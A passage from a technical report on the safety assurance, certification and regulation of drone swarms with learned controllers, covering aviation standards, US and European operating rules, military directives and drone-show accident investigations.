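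Even before the targeted tests, the statistical evidence was weaker than the pass suggests. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true success rate from about 57% to 63%, so it does not establish that the rate is at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the team compared it with an average of 15.5 steps, and many missions could have exceeded 20. The published formula for the success requirement also swaps two outcomes, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a printing error, but reviewers of a real safety case would have to catch such mistakes.

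### A safety case for the swarm

AERoS starts with hazards for the whole group, such as robots blocking an important route. Abeywickrama and colleagues then write requirements for normal operation, operation with some faulty robots, and the worst acceptable case. This is a useful addition to AMLAS because a large swarm will usually have some faulty robots.

Some of these requirements are much easier to test than others. One allows fewer than one high-impact collision per day of operation without faults. By the rule of three, three days without such a collision would support that with 95% confidence. Another allows less than a 0.1% increase in these collisions when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If this means a relative increase, a team would have to record more than five million collisions with the fault and as many without it. At one collision a day, that would take about 15,000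 years for each condition. Safety engineers can avoid setting requirements that are impractical to test by calculating how many trials they would need before they agree on a threshold.

The test environment is also much smaller than the intended one. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked nearly all the requirements in a simulated copy of a laboratory 4 m on each side, but the cloakroom is intended for events with 50 to 10,000 people. Their later trials with real robots showed that even a detailed simulator can give overly favourable results.

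AERoS does not cover robots that learn, and suggests applying AMLAS to them. The reinforcement-learning version of AMLAS has only been tried on a single simulated vehicle. A team with a trained swarm therefore has to combine the AERoS and AMLAS arguments itself. It also has to show that results for one robot's policy still hold when all its neighbours are running the same policy.

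## Do aviation standards accept a controller trained by reinforcement learning?

Aviation standards do not yet accept a controller trained by reinforcement learning if the safety evidence has to come from the controller itself. The main aviation standard for machine learning is still a draft, and its first edition will cover only supervised learning. In June 2026, the European regulator, EASA, proposed guidance that includes reinforcement learning, but the guidance is not binding. The US regulator decides case by case and began with a network that only advises a pilot. ASTM F3269 lets a developer put a learned policy behind a monitor and a backup, but the safety evidence must then come from those two parts.

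### How the severity of a failure sets the workload

Testing alone cannot establish the lowest failure rates, so aviation standards also govern how developers build software. Engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed. The worst outcome sets the function's development assurance level, from A to E, which determines how much evidence the developers must produce. The table shows the usual scheme for large airliners. The last column gives the number of objectives in the software standard DO-178C.

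| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate of such failures | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
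| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 |

The rates apply to the aircraft's systems. For software, DO-178C requires a stricter process, intended to leave fewer mistakes, instead of a failure rate. At Level C, for example, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision.

A drone carries no passengers, so the level depends mainly on who is below it and what else is in the air. The same policy could be Level D over an empty field and Level A near an airport.

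### Where learning breaks the chain

As the first section explained, developers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights in a trained policy. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US regulator, adds that existing standards assume that people write the design for other people to read and audit. In machine learning, an algorithm produces the detailed design from data.

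Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that stops a robot when it comes within half a metre of an obstacle. If the testers never place an obstacle that close, the coverage report shows that the line never ran. A network's code consists of multiplications and additions that run for every input, so a single test in an empty room can reach 100% coverage without checking how the robot responds to obstacles.

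Another problem arises after training, when developers convert the network from powerful computers to run on a small processor in the aircraft. The conversion can change its outputs slightly, but engineers can control this with conventional methods, by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

### What the draft standard covers

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill these gaps. Its standard has two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. As the committee presented it in August 2025, the first issue has three main limits:

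- The developers must use supervised learning, so every training example comes with a correct answer.
- Training must finish before the system enters service, and the weights must then stay fixed.
- The function may be no more critical than Level C.

The standard treats the model and the data processing it needs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". For the drones in *LEARN*, that unit would include the code that keeps only the middle row of each depth grid. This is sensible, because an error in that code could remove an obstacle from the network's input even if the network itself works correctly.

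The limits would exclude most of the policies in this report. GLAS and the ACAS Xu networks could qualify on their training method, because GLAS learned from a planner's solutions and the ACAS Xu networks learned from a table. *LEARN* and the forest-flying drones of Choi and colleagues could not, because both used reinforcement learning. GCBF+ is borderline because its policy imitates corrected actions, as in supervised learning, but many of the situations it learns from are produced by running the policy. Even a qualifying method would not be enough for a function that keeps drones away from airliners, because a failure of that function could be catastrophic.

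The ban on learning in flight is separate from the exclusion of reinforcement learning, since a policy trained by trial and error can have its weights fixed before flight. Unlike with supervised learning, though, there is no list of correct answers to check the policy against. A developer could use the policy to label a data set and then train a second network on those labels by supervised learning. The second network might satisfy the wording of the exclusion, but its labels would be only as safe as the first policy.

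The schedule has slipped. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page gave 30 June 2027 as the target for both a report on worked use cases and a gap analysis of reinforcement learning, which identifies what the standard lacks, not how to comply with it. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, for which EUROCAE lists no date.

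### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, cope with small disturbances and perform well on inputs it has not seen before. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. For machine learning, EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W, which adds a second V. Daedalean is a company that develops machine learning for aircraft. The steps are roughly these:

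1. Turn the aircraft's requirements into requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and check that they represent the intended conditions.
3. Choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of success.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the training and its result. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Verify the converted model and integrate it with the other software.
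8. Check the data and the learning independently, then verify the component against its requirements.

EASA set out objectives for these steps in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only supervised learning completed before flight, and will not accept learned parts at Level A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level for a network just because it is part of a larger system.

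The first approvals were likely to be for modest functions, starting with systems that warn of a runway overrun, then those that detect other traffic (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

### Levels of AI and the proposed rules

EASA also classifies systems by how much they leave to people, as it explained in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the AI processes information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person decide. At Level 2, it can act automatically while a person oversees it, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the assurance levels, which measure the harm a failure could do.

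Collision avoidance in a swarm appears to fall under Level 3. When two *LEARN* drones fly toward each other at 2 m/s each, the gap between them shrinks by 4 m in the time a person needs to react, about a second, and their distance readings are capped at 2 m. A person therefore cannot approve or correct each swerve, but can supervise the mission or order every drone to land.

EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, does not cover that level. The agency published it on 10 November 2025 to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. It includes Levels 1 and 2, along with supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in data without being given correct answers. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. A swarm like *LEARN*'s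 therefore falls outside the proposal because of both its training method and its autonomy.

Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

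EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, both previously missing. EASA (2026) says such applications could allow operations in which the human user is remote or not present.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post from mefby, summarises the paper's opening chapters. At Level 3A, a person supervises from a distance and steps in when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, no person is involved, and an independent "operational oversight system" can replace the supervisor. In a drone fleet, that system would probably resemble the monitors used in runtime assurance, and would have the same difficulty when many drones need help at once.

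According to the post, EASA also replaces the missing link between requirements and code by having developers define the operational design domain in detail, then show that the system behaves acceptably inside it. This approach depends heavily on the definition, but Werner and colleagues found that EASA gave developers no further guidance on how to write one. For a swarm, the definition would also have to cover the number of neighbours, their spacing and the policy they run.

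### Rewards, simulators and policies

EASA's announcement mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't list objectives for it. Most of the objectives in Issue 02, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, assume a fixed set of data, so any extension to reinforcement learning has to replace them. The three plans that Imrie and colleagues proposed are one candidate replacement. Assessors would face a different problem with each of the three main ingredients.

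**The reward function** takes the place of the correct answers. An assessor can check whether a labelled example has the right label, but a reward only assigns a score to each outcome. In the first section's example, a penalty of 100 points discouraged only risks above 1 in 100. To discourage every risk above one in a million, the penalty would have to be a million points. But at that level of risk, a simulator would produce only one collision in about a million attempts, so the controller would seldom encounter one in training. Training can therefore fail to produce a controller that meets a strict safety requirement, even when the reward expresses that requirement correctly.

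In reinforcement learning, the simulator takes the place of collected data. Issue 02 requires developers to check that data are accurate, complete and representative. The equivalent check for a simulator would cover its physics, delays and sensor errors, including effects that appear only in groups, such as downwash. Developers can rely less on the training software if they verify the finished network separately, as EASA prefers, but this works only if the verification does not share the training simulator's faults.

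**The trained policy** must perform well in situations it did not meet in training, and Issue 02 calls for a measurable limit on how much worse it could do there. Standard methods for calculating such limits assume that test examples are independent and resemble those in use, but a controller's decisions are not independent, because each action changes what the drone senses next. Accuracy per decision can also mislead, because it doesn't show where the errors occur. A policy that acts 50 times a second makes 30,000 decisions in a ten-minute flight. If 99.99% of them are acceptable, about three are not, and those three could come in open air or beside another drone. The evidence therefore has to cover whole flights by whole groups.

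### The FAA starts with applications

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approaches the problem from the other end. EASA writes general guidance before approving many products, while the FAA learns from individual applications and leaves broad standards for later. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the seven principles of the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. Three matter most here:

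- Developers should use existing safety methods unless those are clearly insufficient.
- The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. Early approvals will cover only learned AI.
- AI should begin in less critical functions and lower-risk settings, which include uncrewed aircraft.

None of these principles excludes a policy with fixed weights because of how its developers trained it. In that respect, the FAA's approach is more open than the draft standard. It also offers less certainty, because each developer has to agree with the FAA on what evidence is acceptable, in a document called an issue paper.

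Collins Aerospace described a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, along with its operational design domain, training data and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can meet the rules. The network performs a Level D function, the pilot can ignore its advice, and it replaced a slower conventional algorithm. A reinforcement-learning policy that steers a swarm usually doesn't replace such an algorithm and has no pilot to ignore its mistakes, so the approval is a limited precedent.

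In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways, flight-deck automation and data-sharing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The reviews may bring the agencies' approaches closer, but they do not themselves make any training method acceptable.

### Is the caution justified?

The evidence supports caution about using controllers trained by reinforcement learning for critical functions. *LEARN* and the network that Genin and colleagues checked were both trained this way, and both failed far too often for such functions. These are research systems, and better ones may exist, but none comes close to having the evidence that Level A or B requires.

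There is weaker evidence for treating the training method as the dividing line. The ACAS Xu prototypes that can steer an aircraft into a collision were trained by supervised learning, and verification tools work from a network's weights, however it was trained. Supervised learning does often provide a reference to compare the network against, such as the table behind Christensen and colleagues' safety nets. A rule requiring a trustworthy reference, or equally strong evidence of another kind, would address the problem more directly than a rule against reinforcement learning.

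Caution about learned controllers also has a drawback if the conventional alternative is worse. In a simulated forest, Choi and colleagues' policy succeeded more than twice as often as the best existing method they tested. This supports more trials of learned controllers, but the policy still failed in more than a quarter of its missions and is not ready for approval. Results also vary between tasks: in Huang and colleagues' simulations, a hand-designed method had fewer collisions than the learned policy.

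Regulators also want operating experience before they approve a new method, but developers cannot easily gain that experience without approval. One way to gain it is to start in low-risk settings, which the FAA prefers. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 offers another way, "shadow operations", which gather real-world data before anyone relies on the system. The proposal would also let a system that demonstrably makes flying safer qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure would be catastrophic. This could bring some Level B functions down to Level C, the highest that ED-324 will cover, but the standard would still exclude reinforcement learning.

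Excluding reinforcement learning is hardest to defend at Level D, where failures have minor effects and DO-178C does not require tracing requirements down to individual weights. A frozen policy that suggests routes to a human dispatcher could give regulators experience with reward functions and simulators at little risk. At Levels A and B, it is reasonable to keep the exclusion until someone can show how often a policy fails or prove that it stays within safe limits.

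Some swarms with learned controllers can still fly despite the exclusion, because many small drones fly without certified software, under permissions that depend on the risk of the whole operation.

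## What must an operator show to fly many drones at once?

An operator mainly has to show that the flight will do little harm if the drones fail, not that their controllers always choose safe actions. Civil rules limit where a fleet may fly, how many drones it may contain and who must supervise them. Regulators look more closely at the design as the danger to people grows. The US rules for autonomous weapons come closest to demanding tests of how the controllers behave, but they apply only to armed systems.

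### One pilot, one drone

Most commercial drone flights in the United States follow Part 107, a set of rules for drones under 55 lb that took effect in August 2016. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) explains that, unlike ordinary aviation rules, Part 107 requires no airworthiness certificate for the drone and no flying test for the pilot, only a written one. In return, the pilot has to keep the drone in sight. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reproduces a further rule that nobody may fly, command or act as an observer for more than one drone at a time.

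An operator who wants one pilot to command a group therefore needs a waiver, which is permission to depart from a rule under agreed conditions. The FAA's *ASHub Waiver Instructions* list light shows, agricultural surveys and large-scale mapping as operations that could qualify, provided that automation and monitoring reduce the risk. The applicant identifies the drones and the dates and writes a safety explanation. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* includes an example that the FAA wrote for applicants, in which the fleet has four identical eight-rotor drones.

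A light show operator can satisfy the FAA without analyzing how the controller works. The operator can instead close the ground below to the public, compute every path in advance and give the pilot a single command that lands the whole fleet. A learned policy that chooses paths in flight is harder to approve this way, because reviewers can't inspect the paths beforehand.

Early waivers for flying several drones at once covered one type of aircraft at one place. AviTrader's *AiRXOS receives nationwide approval for multiple unmanned aircraft operations* (2019) describes a broader waiver that let customers of AiRXOS, part of GE Aviation, fly any type of small drone at any Part 107 location in the country, as long as the aircraft and the site met an FAA-approved checklist. A checklist lets one approval cover many aircraft and sites, but it includes only what its writers anticipated. A retrained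 policy could meet the same checklist as the previous version and still behave differently near other drones.

Applicants have also struggled to work out what evidence the FAA wants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that clearer instructions would help applicants supply better information. FAA officials acknowledged that their review process is complex.

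### What Part 108 would change

An operator also needs a waiver or an exemption to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the pilot cannot watch it directly. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Part 108, which the FAA proposed on 7 August 2025, would replace most of these case-by-case approvals with general rules.

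As of 3 December 2026, the FAA had not yet issued the final Part 108 rule (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the law required the FAA to issue it by 7 December. The rest of this section describes the proposed rule, and the final version may differ.

Operators would need either a permit, for lower-risk work, or a certificate. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* lists the limits for each kind of permit. Category 1 covers the emptiest areas and Category 5 the most crowded.

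| Permit | Most aircraft | Heaviest aircraft | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb | 2 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Public-interest work under a government contract | 25 | 110 lb | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | 3 |

A certificate would remove many of these caps, but the operator would need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a documented way to find and deal with hazards.

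The caps limit possible harm, but they are a poor measure of how hard the controller's job is. A hundred delivery drones spread over a county rarely meet, while ten in one field may have to avoid one another constantly. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would judge proposals to fly multiple drones case by case, so a fleet below the cap would not get automatic approval.

### Who is responsible for a hundred drones?

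Part 107 makes the pilot responsible for the flight. Part 108 would move most of that responsibility to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would watch the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. The FAA argues that many of these drones fly themselves and do not need constant attention from a pilot.

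The proposal sets no universal number of drones per coordinator. The manufacturer would state a ratio in the aircraft's manual, according to Pilot Institute. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes the general limit as the number of aircraft one person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions.

The emergency half of that limit is much harder to meet. The ratio of drones to coordinators should be based on the worst event that could affect all the drones at once, because a ratio based on average workload will be too high. Suppose a coordinator watches 20 drones, and each needs three minutes of attention once in 50 flight hours. That averages just over a minute of work per hour, but a satellite outage that affects all 20 at once creates an hour of work to do in a few minutes. The ratio can be high only if all the drones can reach safety without help.

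### Agreeing routes before take-off

The main protection between drones from different operators would be strategic deconfliction, which means resolving conflicts between routes before anyone takes off. It works like this:

1. Each operator shares a flight plan made up of connected blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time.
2. Software looks for blocks from different plans that overlap in both space and time.
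3. If it finds an overlap, one of the operators changes the route or the schedule.
4. During the flight, the software checks that each drone stays inside its blocks. This step is called conformance monitoring.

Companies called automated data service providers would run the software under a separate new rule, Part 146. An operator could act as its own provider. Delivery companies near Dallas have been testing such a system with the FAA and NASA. The proposal would require strategic deconfliction in controlled airspace and in areas of Category 3 or above. Category 3 begins within a mile of a group of 25 people.

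As with Hsieh's corridors, the plan protects the drones only while they stay inside their blocks. If each drone in a fleet of 100 is inside its block 99% of the time, an average of one drone is outside its block at any moment. A learned policy that successfully swerves around a bird may take a drone out of its block.

Blocks of airspace also offer little protection within a dense swarm. Twenty drones flying a metre apart cannot each have a block with a useful margin, so their operator would probably file one block for the whole group. That block keeps other operators away from the swarm, but only the policy and any backup controllers prevent collisions within it.

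### Who gives way?

Drones currently have to give way to every other aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this for some crewed aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comments, sets out when a drone would still have to yield:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, either through ADS-B Out, the standard transmitter, or through an approved alternative.
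- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The encounter happens in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports.
- The encounter happens over a Category 5 area, within half a mile of a group of at least 2,500 people.

Drones would have to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting their position only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Anywhere else, the pilot of such an aircraft would have to avoid the drone. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters legally fly without a transmitter, and police or military crews may have permission to switch theirs off.

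More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed right of way. Many objected that the rules would be confusing or that crewed aircraft could not yield to drones in practice. The second objection is strong because a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit, and pilots cannot yield to one they haven't noticed. The proposal would settle who is at fault in a collision but would do little to prevent one.

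Drone companies disagree about the alternative of making every BVLOS drone detect silent aircraft. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that Amazon Prime Air supports detect-and-avoid equipment on all Part 108 drones, partly because it also helps with birds and kites. Wing, another delivery company, opposes a requirement to detect silent aircraft, arguing that the safety benefit would not always justify the added weight and complexity. The airline pilots' union ALPA objects to shifting any of the duty to avoid collisions onto crewed aircraft. In January 2026 the FAA asked for 14 more days of comments, mainly about cheap portable beacons that could make silent aircraft visible.

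### The gaps that GAO found

A policy cannot learn to avoid an aircraft that none of its sensors detects. GAO reviewed the ways to detect crewed aircraft at low altitude and found that each misses something.

| Equipment | What it detects | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Aircraft that broadcast, up to a few miles away | Misses silent aircraft; hills block the signal; satellite positions can be false or missing |
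| Camera | Silent aircraft too | Clouds; birds that look like aircraft |
| Microphones | Engine and propeller noise | Wind and road noise; added weight |
| Ground radar | Silent aircraft too, day and night | Short range; hard to move |

Most BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B receivers. Their range is valuable because crewed aircraft are fast. If a helicopter at 60 m/s and a drone at 20 m/s fly straight at each other, detecting the helicopter at three miles leaves about a minute to react, while detecting it with a camera at 500 m leaves six seconds. ADS-B also updates at least once a second. With a radar that sweeps every 12 seconds, the two aircraft would close by almost a kilometre between readings.

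US Department of Transportation officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid traffic. ADS-B positions come from satellite navigation, which can also give the drone a wrong reading of its own position. A second kind of sensor would help, as it does for a runtime monitor.

The larger gap is in informing crewed aircraft of drones' positions. The FAA generally forbids drones to transmit ADS-B because so many transmitters could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Drones broadcast a separate signal, Remote ID, but the FAA intended it for identification, and one research group told GAO that its range varies greatly between devices. Drones and crewed aircraft therefore have no shared channel for broadcasting their positions.

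The FAA wants a new two-way system and expects the first parts of its future airspace network around 2035. GAO found that the agency had not worked out roles, costs or the order of the technical steps. One FAA roadmap shows work on detect-and-avoid running until 2030 but lists no milestones after 2026. GAO recommended that the FAA fill these gaps, and the Department of Transportation agreed. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the BVLOS rule and waivers instead.

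The missing channel matters less for a single swarm, because its operator can give every drone the same radio, as Chiu and colleagues did with *LEARN*. It becomes a problem when two operators' fleets meet. Organisations including MIT Lincoln Laboratory are developing a version of the ACAS collision-avoidance system for small drones, and the FAA has asked for comments on how drones using it should communicate. The agency told GAO that it has no long-term plan for direct links between aircraft and is leaving industry to determine its own needs.

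### Would anyone examine the controller under Part 108?

A drone would need "airworthiness acceptance" instead of a traditional airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would test the aircraft and declare that it meets industry standards that the FAA has accepted. The FAA could inspect the manufacturer's facilities and data, but would not normally analyse the learned policy itself. The design requirements include reliable software and hardware, as Nilsson notes, so the scrutiny of a learned controller would depend on the accepted standards. A standard that required a monitor and backup, similar to ASTM F3269, would lead to very different evidence from one that required only a number of successful flights.

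One reason the FAA gives for the faster process is that a manufacturer may build a model for only a few months before replacing it. Rapid replacement also limits what anyone can learn from operating experience, because each new control policy restarts the count of failure-free hours.

Part 108 would at least produce better records. Operators would report flight hours, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that took a drone into an unauthorised area. Manufacturers would keep flight data for at least two years. Regulators could then calculate failure rates for real fleets, which is rarely possible with data from published research flights.

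### Europe's approach: score the operation

Europe and the UK use a method called SORA, short for Specific Operations Risk Assessment. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed it for flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need full aircraft certification. In version 2.5, the operator works through these main steps:

1. Score the ground risk from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people per square kilometre below. A drone up to 3 m across that flies at up to 35 m/s scores 4 where there are fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and 6 where there are between 500 and 5,000.
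2. Lower that score with measures that protect people, such as a parachute or flying where buildings shelter them.
3. Grade the air risk from a to d, according to how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. Restricting the route or the hours can lower the grade. The grade that remains determines how well the drone has to detect and avoid traffic.
4. Combine the two results into an assurance level from I to VI, called the SAIL.
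5. Show that the drone will not escape into neighbouring areas where it could do more harm.
6. Provide evidence for a list of safety objectives on design, maintenance, crew training and weather. A higher SAIL demands stronger evidence.

| Final ground risk | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
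| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Suppose a delivery drone starts with a ground risk of 6, and a parachute and buildings that shelter people reduce the risk to 4. With air risk c, the operation is at SAIL IV. If the operator can show that encounters with crewed aircraft are rare enough for air risk b, the operation drops to SAIL III.

Each SAIL corresponds to a limit on how often the operation may go out of control. The limit is once in 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III and once in 10,000 at SAIL IV. Demonstrating these rates through flight testing alone would take 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free hours, by the rule of three. A company could fly that many hours, but not the billions needed to demonstrate the targets for airliners.

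At the lower levels, SORA does not require an analysis of the policy, and the authority can often accept declarations from the operator and manufacturer. In the EU, EASA reviews the drone's design at SAIL IV and requires a type certificate, its full approval of an aircraft design, at V and VI. A learned controller then faces the difficulties with aviation standards described in the previous section. Developers can use Step 5 to stay at the lower levels. If an independent device can end the flight at the boundary, a faulty policy cannot take the drone over a crowd.

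The UK has its own edition, UK SORA. Applicants there must also take account of the Civil Aviation Authority's Decision No. 60, in force since October 2026.

### Fifty drones with the score of one

Neither the ground score nor the air grade depends on how many drones fly together. Fifty drones that each just meet the SAIL III target would together lose control about once every 20 hours. The rate per flight hour is unchanged, but someone who lives beside the depot is exposed to all 50.

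Several drones can also fail from the same cause, and emergency crews would find it much harder to cope with 50 drones brought down by one gust than with 50 separate incidents. SORA does not forbid one pilot from supervising several drones, so the authority has to judge these problems from the operator's account of crew workload, shared failures and emergency plans. If the drones in a swarm share a policy, a useful account would state how many could fail together and where they would come down.

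### Military rules

The January 2023 edition of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, along with some less autonomous ones. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some weapons that defend bases or ships under human supervision.

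The directive comes closer than the civil rules to examining learned behaviour. Developers have to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. No civil regime described here requires tests against someone trying to make the controller fail. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

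The directive requires more testing if the system changes after operational testing. Testers rerun software checks to make sure that critical safety features still work, and they look for new operating states. Retraining a policy would count as a change, but a neural network has no written list of operating states to compare before and after, so testers would have to define states from the weapon's observed behaviour. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate or minimum number of trials, so two programmes could both comply with very different amounts of evidence.

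The directive does not cover unarmed drones. When a service flies a reconnaissance swarm, its ordinary flight-safety rules cover the risk that the drones will hit one another or a passing helicopter.

In the UK, the Military Aviation Authority writes those rules. Like the civil authorities, it sorts remotely piloted aircraft by risk, with lighter demands on small drones kept away from people. For higher-risk aircraft, a named senior officer called a duty holder is personally accountable for the risk to life. The duty holder relies on a safety case to show that this risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The safety case can use any of the evidence in the earlier sections, from proofs to backup controllers, but one officer has to decide how much is enough for a learned policy that nobody can check by reading it.

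## What has happened when drone fleets were deployed?

Accidents in the drone fleets with the best public documentation have come from strong wind, a missed launch step, false altitude readings and unnoticed obstacles. None of the investigations described here identified a learned controller as a cause. This is weak evidence about whether learned controllers are safe, because the drones in the shows flew preset paths, and delivery companies and armed forces rarely disclose which parts of their software were trained.

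### Melbourne: 427 drones in the harbour

In a drone show, hundreds of small drones carry lights and form pictures in the sky. Designers plan every path in advance, and each drone follows its own list of timed waypoints without reacting to the others. The drones in the Melbourne show passed within about 1.5 m of one another and had no sensors for avoiding collisions, so their safety depended on every drone keeping to its planned position and timing.

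On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 Damoda Newton 2.2 drones beside Victoria Harbour, in Melbourne's Docklands, and 427 ended up in the water. TII, whose account appears in the section on backup controllers, attributed the losses to a technical fault. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) found that the wind was too strong for the drones.

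The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 m/s. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 m/s on the ground, and the pilot remarked that they had not tested the wind at the height where the drones would fly. The operator's wind plan included sending up a single drone to measure it as an option, but neither pilot knew this. The lead pilot had spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show's flight paths to clear a boat's mast. The port had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes, so the 10-minute show had to start on time or be cancelled.

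The control laptop displayed the wind speed, which its software estimated from how far the drones leaned and how hard their motors worked. The reading passed the drones' limit soon after launch, but neither pilot knew about the display, and it had no alarm. Less than a minute after the launch command, the drones moved as programmed over the water, where the wind reached 18.5 m/s. Wind force grows with the square of the speed, so the force on the drones was more than five times what it would have been at their limit. Drones in the upper layers fell into the lower ones, and at least 11 crossed the geofence, a boundary stored in each drone's software.

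The laptop warned the pilots when a drone was more than 0.8 m from its target, but the operating instructions treated the warning as information to monitor. If two neighbouring drones 1.5 m apart drifted equally towards each other, they would collide before either triggered the warning.

The backups depended on the same motors as normal flight. The pilot's first command for the whole swarm to hold position failed because no drones were selected. The second reached every drone that was still connected. According to the manufacturer's analysis, most drones then tried to hold position, could not produce enough lift in that wind, and sank into the harbour. The ATSB's summary instead attributes most of the descents to automatic failsafe modes. The exact split is uncertain because the manufacturer had only the laptop's records and flight logs from drones that had stayed out of the water. On either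 account, the drones needed a backup because of the wind, and the same wind made holding position impossible. Ordering all 500 drones back to the launch site would probably have caused more collisions, because they could not detect one another.

The closed harbour and an exclusion zone for spectators limited the danger to people, and the copilot switched off the motors of one drone that was flying away. The parts that failed were conventional: the wind checks, the display, and preset paths that did not account for the wind. The operator has since added test flights to measure the wind, several points where the crew can stop a launch, and a second approved pilot. The ATSB also recommended that the manufacturer add a wind alarm.

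Another Australian show lost 89 drones at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026, and no one was injured. ATSB (2026) lists the event as a collision with terrain and a data-link occurrence, which suggests a radio problem, but the investigation is still open. The drones' control method is undisclosed.

### Orlando: the flight paths that were never sent

A show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 lost far fewer drones but seriously injured a child. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the launch in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

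About five of the 500 drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew fixed the network, restarted the fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. The other drones all appeared ready, but at take-off the layers rose unevenly. The operator later found that nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths. As the drones moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell. One flew towards the audience, and a drone hit a child in the face and chest.

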